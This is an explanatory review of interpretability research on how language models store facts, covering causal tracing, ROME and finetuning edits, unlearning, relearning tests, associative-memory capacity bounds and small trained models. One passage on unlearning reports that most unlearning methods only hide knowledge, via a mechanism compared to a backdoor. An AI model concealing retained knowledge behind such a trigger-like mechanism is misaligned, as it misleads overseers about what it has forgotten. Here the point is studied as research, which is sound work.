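An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. This score was compared with the tracing effect at the same layer, measured by restoring five MLP outputs at a time.

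At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success (the rewrite score) was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the trace was stronger. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then regressed the rewrite score on layer and tracing effect across nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

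These figures are less striking than they look because ROME almost always succeeded. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from failures at that layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain.

Their other experiments are harder to dismiss on these grounds. They added MEMIT, two kinds of finetuning and several tasks, including erasing the true answer and making it more likely. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving 41.5% unexplained. Adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in an artificial task, in which they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject, as in causal tracing. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and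 when they measured the trace only at the last subject token.

This refutes the idea that researchers can use a causal trace to choose which layer to edit for a given fact. It also undermines the argument that a successful edit confirms the trace, since edits succeed in layers where the trace is weak. It doesn't refute the claim that MLP layers store facts, or show that causal tracing misidentifies the activations that carry them. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions, and they credit tracing with leading researchers to look at the last subject token.

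An override would explain the mismatch. Suppose layers 4 to 8 together add 3 in the direction for "Paris" at the token "Tower". An edit to layer 15 that adds 6 in the direction for "Rome" could change the answer without altering the weights that supply "Paris". If a model has several routes to the same fact, an edit's success would also depend less on where the trace peaks. Even the erasure task can't rule out an override, because it measures only whether the model stops giving the true answer.

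### Looking for lookup layers in Gemma-2 9B

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that another kind of localisation is useful. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the answer. In their view, this favours components that extract an attribute at the end of the prompt over those that look it up. They searched Gemma-7B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3 8B for the fact-lookup mechanism, their term for the MLP layers that add the attribute to the subject's representation.

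For sports, they used a dataset of 1,567 baseball, basketball and American football players from the *Fact Finding* project. They trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the athlete's sport and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose quickly.

| Model | Layers in the model | Lookup layers for sports |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 2–7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 | 2–8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | 2–8 |

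In Gemma-2 9B, these layers are in the first fifth of the network, close to layers 2 to 6, where the *Fact Finding* team had located the same step in Pythia. Guo and colleagues also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how readable the sport was. They left these heads out because earlier studies of other models had given the main role to MLP layers, so the restriction to MLP layers is an assumption carried over from those models.

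CounterFact answers do not fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so for that dataset they used path patching. Ordinary patching of an MLP output changes what every later component receives. Path patching changes only what one chosen receiver gets. If $x$ is the residual stream that an attention head reads at "Tower", and $m$ is the output of the MLP under test, the head receives

$$x - m + m'$$

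where $m'$ is the same MLP's output in a corrupted run. Everything else that reads the stream still gets $x$. The change in the final answer then measures how much the MLP contributes through that head.

Guo and colleagues patched paths in two stages. They first patched the direct path from each attention head and MLP layer to the output, and took the extraction mechanism to be the components with large effects on the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. They then patched the paths from each MLP layer to that mechanism, and kept the MLPs that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02. The second stage can therefore detect an MLP that supplies the location at the "Tower" token.

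The appendix gives the size of the lookup set for CounterFact as 1,130,364,928 weights, which is exactly 22 of Gemma-2 9B's MLP matrices. Each MLP layer has three matrices, so the set must include weights from at least eight layers, making it at least as spread out as the set for sports.

### Do edits to the lookup layers go deeper?

Guo and colleagues finetuned the chosen weights on the new answers instead of using ROME, and included other facts and general text in the training to limit side effects. They compared finetuning the lookup layers with finetuning an equally large selection based on causal tracing, random selections, and all the weights. Nearly all the edits worked on the prompts used for training, but the results differed in tests designed to detect whether the old fact was still there.

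The simplest test was to ask about the same fact in a multiple-choice question. After the researchers gave 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport more often than the others, by more than 40 percentage points on average across the three models. Lookup edits to CounterFact facts also carried over best to multiple-choice questions.

Another experiment trained models to forget the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns show how often a model still gave the right answer for these players.

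| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Selected by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |
| Random selection | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |

Causal tracing did badly here, but training only the lookup layers was just modestly better than training everything. The task is also a weak test of forgetting. Every player in the group has the same answer, so a model could do well by avoiding the word "basketball" without losing any information about the players. A score of 11% is below the 25% expected by chance with four options, which suggests that the model did avoid the word to some extent. Giving individual athletes different wrong sports does not have this problem.

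For a second test, Guo and colleagues adapted a method from Deeb and Roger. They retrained an edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport does not reveal another's, so if the model recovers the answers it was not retrained on, the edit must have left that information in the weights. Models edited in the layers chosen by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of those answers, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

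Finally, Guo and colleagues trained probes for the three sports on the unedited athletes and applied them to the edited ones. In models edited by output-based methods, the probes still recovered the original sport almost perfectly in early layers. After lookup edits, they mostly recovered the new sport, and did so earlier in the network. This comparison somewhat favours the lookup layers, because the researchers had chosen those layers with the same kind of probe.

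### The separate results for Gemma-2 9B

Most of these results are averages over three models, and the appendix suggests that the contrast is weaker in Gemma-2 9B. In that model, training all the weights, all the MLPs or a random set of MLPs did about as well on the probe test as training the lookup layers. Only the output-based methods were clearly worse. After edits guided by attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, probes could read the original sport perfectly across many layers.

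Another test on Gemma-2 9B gave a similar ranking. The researchers appended trainable vectors to the prompt, optimised them to recover the correct sports for half the edited athletes, and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose above 60% when output-based methods had chosen the weights to edit, but stayed below 40% when the edits were made to the lookup layers, all MLPs or all weights. Guessing among the three sports would give 33%.

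The proposed explanation for causal tracing's failure does not fit Gemma-2 9B well either. In this model, unlike the other two, causal tracing gave high scores to some of the early lookup layers. In the edit of 16 CounterFact facts whose weight counts match Gemma-2 9B, causal tracing selected 36% of the lookup weights and 30% of the weights in the extraction MLPs. Attribution patching selected 9% and 60% respectively, which fits the explanation much better.

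These experiments make a good case against choosing weights by their effect on the output, and a weaker one that Gemma-2 9B stores athletes' sports in MLP layers 2 to 8. An early edit affects all later computation, which alone could make it robust. If the edit made an athlete's name resemble that of a baseball player, later layers would retrieve "baseball" in any format and the old sport would be hard to read everywhere, even though the edit had changed the athlete's identity rather than the stored link to a sport. Asking the edited models about the same athletes' teams or birthplaces would help distinguish a changed identity from a changed link. Guo and colleagues checked other athletes and general knowledge instead.

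### Knowledge that is hidden and knowledge that is gone

Training a model to forget raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Deeb and Roger developed their relearning test because it was unclear whether unlearning methods remove information from the weights or only make it harder to reach. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's work in Anthropic's fellowship programme suggested that most such methods only hide knowledge. They also compared the models' neurons before and after unlearning, and they describe the mechanism behind the forgetting that generalised best as similar to a backdoor, a change that makes a model behave differently when it detects a certain kind of input.

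If unlearning works like this, the weights that changed most belong to the mechanism that blocks the answer, and they may be far from the weights that store the fact. Comparing a model before and after unlearning would then be a misleading way to find where the fact is stored.

Recovery tests are more informative, but only when they recover facts. If retraining on some facts restores others that cannot be guessed from them, the edited weights were not the only place the model stored those other facts. If no other facts return, the edit may have removed them, or the test may have been too weak, as it seems to have been for CounterFact.

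## Small trained models and proofs about how many facts MLPs can hold

Editing and unlearning experiments are hard to interpret partly because nobody has a complete list of the facts in a pretrained model. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on invented facts, or construct weights by hand and prove how many facts those weights can hold. This work shows how MLP layers can store facts and whether training leads a model to use them that way.

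### Facts as a sum of outer products

The simplest memory for facts is a single matrix. If each subject has a key vector $k_i$ and each answer a value vector $v_i$, the matrix is

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix containing every product of an entry of $v_i$ with an entry of $k_i$. Teuvo Kohonen described this kind of linear associative memory in 1972, and ROME treats an MLP's output matrix in a similar way. Multiplying the matrix by a key gives

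$$W k_i = (k_i \cdot k_i)\,v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (k_j \cdot k_i)\,v_j$$

The memory returns the value whose dot product with this result is largest. The first term favours the correct value, and the rest is interference from facts with overlapping keys.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower has the key $(1, 0)$ and the Colosseum has $(0.6, 0.8)$, while the values for Paris and Rome are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Then

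$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Paris scores 1 and Rome 0.6, so the answer is right despite the overlap. Adding the Pantheon, also in Rome, with the key $(0.6, -0.8)$ raises Rome's score for the Eiffel Tower to 1.2, and the memory gives the wrong city. No other matrix would help, because the keys of the two Roman buildings add up to a multiple of the tower's key, so any matrix that scores Rome above Paris for both of them must also do so for the tower.

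### How many associations fit in a matrix

Perpendicular keys would avoid interference, but a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that random, overlapping keys allow far more facts, because the right answer only has to score higher than the other answers. The number of facts then grows in proportion to $d^2$, the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors.

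Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the exact limit in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. For large $n$, a $d \times d$ matrix can store $n$ random associations if $d^2$ is above $2n\ln n$, and no matrix can do so below that value. The logarithm arises because the right answer must outscore every wrong one. If the right answer scores about 1, each wrong answer has a random score with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above zero, and setting that score equal to 1 gives the limit.

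For a matrix with Gemma-2 2B's width of 2,304, the formula gives about 216,000 associations, or 25 weights for each. That is 94 times as many associations as with perpendicular keys. The figure is rough, because a finite-size correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture would raise it to about 300,000. Their proof for the plain sum of outer products guarantees success only up to about 60,000. According to *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026), the best matrix does better than the plain sum because it raises each correct score just above the highest incorrect one. With the plain sum, correct scores vary widely, and some fall below that level.

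### Bits per parameter

Information theory limits how many facts any architecture can store with a given number of parameters. If each of $F$ facts has one of $F$ possible answers, recording them all takes $F\log_2 F$ bits, or about 20 million bits for a million facts. A parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, so the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to $F \log F$.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits trained models hold. They invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers, which amount to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models with up to half a billion parameters on biographies of these people and calculated the stored information from the models' loss on the facts alone. Capacity reached about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times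 in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random token sequences, which have no patterns to learn. They compared the information in the data with the number of bits needed to encode it with the model's help, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The two studies measure different things, since this one uses arbitrary strings and the other uses facts expressed in varied sentences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats their results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

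At 2 bits per parameter, the 2.02 billion non-embedding parameters of Gemma-2 2B could hold about 4 billion bits, enough for the attributes of about 85 million of these invented people. The model probably holds far fewer facts than that, because most facts are rare in ordinary training text and the parameters must also store other material. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training tokens were useless.

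These measurements cover whole models, so they do not show which weights hold the facts. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed every MLP layer, the remaining parameters still stored about 2 bits each after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, removing the MLP layers reduced capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention can therefore store facts as densely as a full transformer if the facts are repeated often enough, while MLP layers seem to help with rarer ones. At 100 exposures, models with gated MLPs, the kind Gemma-2 uses, stored up to 1.3 times less than models with ungated MLPs.

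Nichani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens. They proved that this model can store the facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP. In experiments with 1,024 facts, trained models stayed accurate when MLP parameters were exchanged for attention parameters, as long as attention was large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

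They also proved that a simplified attention model can learn the relation before the subject, so for a time it answers a question about France's capital with an arbitrary capital. The heads in Pythia that promote every answer of the right type would be enough for this first stage. How long the stage lasts depends on the training method. Li, Di and colleagues (*Muon Learns Facts Better*, 2026) found that, with 64 subjects and 16 relations, subjects took about twice as long to learn as relations under idealised gradient descent, but about equally long under an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser.

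### Building a fact-storing MLP without training

In July 2026, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, showed how to write down the weights of a gated MLP that stores a given list of facts. "Hebbian" refers to the old idea in neuroscience that connections strengthen between cells that are active together, which is what a sum of outer products does. The basic construction has three steps:

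1. Draw the two reading vectors of each neuron at random. The neuron's activation is the product of their dot products with the input, without GELU.
2. Run each key $k_i$ through these neurons and record the list of activations, $\phi(k_i)$.
3. Set the output matrix to $\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$.

The output matrix is again a linear associative memory, but its keys are now lists of neuron activations. The overlap between two such lists is approximately the square of the overlap between the original keys, which makes moderate overlaps much smaller. In the example with three buildings, each Roman key overlaps with the tower's by 0.6, which squares to 0.36. Rome's total score for the Eiffel Tower falls from 1.2 to 0.72 while Paris still scores 1, so the MLP can store three facts that no matrix could.

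Exact squares would require about 2.7 million neurons at Gemma-2 2B's width, which is why the construction approximates them with a smaller random set. For random keys and values, Garcia and colleagues proved a lower bound on the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one:

$$\text{margin} \geq 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of neurons, $d$ the width of the stream and $C$ a constant. The margin is positive once $md$ exceeds a multiple of $F \log F$, so the number of parameters grows at the theoretical minimum rate. The construction needs an extra logarithmic factor when its size is measured in bits. It also needs more parameters when keys or values cluster, as the vectors for similar landmarks in a real model probably do.

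Even with the minimum growth rate, the construction's most efficient variant, which fits the matrices by least squares, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, any MLP can be rewritten as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs. But this algebraic identity holds whether or not the MLP stores facts, so it isn't evidence about what trained models do.

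### The constructed MLP inside a transformer

Inside a transformer, attention passes the MLP a key mixed with noise from other tokens. Garcia and colleagues placed frozen MLPs in a one-layer transformer and trained the rest of it to find a key among junk tokens and output the matching value. The number of parameters needed still grew with $F \log F$, and the best construction needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP. In a related test, an MLP that gave the right answer for every clean key was reliable inside the transformer only when its margin was large enough to tolerate the noise.

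They also used this arrangement to edit facts. They trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP that stored each book's author, then replaced the MLP with one that stored a revised list, without changing anything else. With 10% of the facts changed, the swap scored 0.999 on a measure that combines whether the edits worked, whether they held when prompts were reworded, and whether other facts stayed the same. AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method they tested, scored 0.550. These MLPs were trained by gradient descent, but swaps with constructed ones also scored above 0.98.

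This swap removes the weights that held the old facts, so the old associations cannot remain in the MLP beneath an override, as they can after a ROME edit. The swap worked, so the rest of the transformer either had not learned its own copy of the old facts or had learned one too weak to interfere. However, the researchers had put the facts in the MLP before training the other weights. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can use an MLP as a replaceable store, but not that ordinary training produces one.

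### When the embeddings hold the facts

These constructions assume that the subject's vector only identifies the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues found attributes in the subject's vector when they probed pretrained models, and they also studied small models whose subject embeddings can change during training. In their account, the embedding contains all the subject's attributes, and the MLP only selects the one that answers the question.

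Suppose the code for Paris is $(1, -1)$ and the code for iron is $(1, 1)$. The Eiffel Tower's embedding joins them into $(1, -1, 1, 1)$, with the location in block 1 and the material in block 2. The relation token supplies a number $j$, which is 1 for location and 2 for material. For each coordinate $c$ in block $\ell$, the MLP computes

$$\text{ReLU}(c - 2|\ell - j|) - \text{ReLU}(-c - 2|\ell - j|)$$

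If the question is about location, block 1 passes through unchanged and block 2 becomes zero, so the output is the code for Paris. The same weights work for any landmark, because they contain nothing about the tower or Paris.

With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, this design needs only $6R\log_2 N + 1$ embedding dimensions and a small MLP. It stores the facts in the embedding table instead of the MLP, and because every subject needs its own embedding, the total number of parameters is similar.

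To see whether training finds such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With trainable embeddings, the models memorised up to 16 relations perfectly at a width of 128. With embeddings fixed at random values, 16 relations required a width of 512. Linear readouts recovered the attributes almost perfectly from the trainable embeddings but did no better than chance on the fixed ones.

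### A frozen MLP tested on new facts

In the most direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model's weights and randomly reassigned every subject's attributes. They used the linear readouts from the original embeddings to calculate a new embedding for each subject that encoded its new attributes. They then tested the model on the new facts without further training.

The frozen MLP achieved what the paper describes as "substantial" accuracy on this test, which an MLP that stored the original pairs should fail. It had therefore learned a general way of selecting attributes. Models trained with fixed embeddings scored near chance on the same test. The same architecture can therefore store facts in different places, depending on which weights are trained.

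The new embeddings contained the answers by design, so the test shows that the MLP can select an attribute but doesn't rule out that it also stored something about the original facts. Errors in models too small to memorise everything provide separate evidence. If the embeddings hold a subject's attributes in too little space, the model should often answer with a different attribute of the same subject.

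| Embeddings | Width | Accuracy | Errors that give another attribute of the same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Fixed | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Trainable | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Fixed | 256 | 55% | 39% |

Random errors would fall into this category only 0.37% of the time. The pattern would be harder to find in Gemma-2 because all relations in the experiment shared the same pool of answers, whereas a real model can rule out "iron" as a city without using any information about the tower.

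Every subject in these random-fact experiments was also a single token with its own embedding. In Gemma-2, many names share the token "Tower", so its embedding cannot contain the attributes of the Eiffel Tower. Early MLP layers could store these attributes and add them during subject enrichment, and later layers could then select among them. Both accounts may therefore be right about Gemma-2, but for different layers.

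### An experiment to separate the accounts in Gemma-2

Together, these results establish that MLPs can store facts efficiently and that a trained transformer need not use them that way. To find out which MLP layers in Gemma-2 store facts and which only select, researchers could adapt the frozen-MLP test to the residual stream. They would first finetune the model on invented landmarks with randomly assigned cities, materials and architects, so that a name gives no clue to the answers. After a chosen layer $L$, they would fit linear readouts for each attribute at the last token of the name, and then make two separate changes to the vector there:

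- **Replace the attributes** with those of a randomly chosen set, while keeping the rest of the vector.
- **Remove the attributes** by setting each readout to its average over all landmarks.

If the layers after $L$ only select, the answers should follow the replaced attributes and fail when the attributes are removed. If those layers look up facts from the landmark's identity, they should often restore the original answers after the attributes are removed. The attribute swaps on cities in Gemma-2 2B resemble the replacement test, but they changed one attribute at a time and did not test removal.

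A restored answer could also come from a copy of the attribute that the linear readouts missed. To check this, researchers could repeat the removal with the original pretrained weights in the MLP layers after $L$, as in the weight-grafting experiments. Those weights could decode a hidden copy but could not look up the fact. If the answer disappears only with the pretrained weights, the finetuned MLP layers after $L$ were probably storing it. Repeating the procedure for different values of $L$ would show where storage ends and selection begins, at least for facts learned by finetuning.
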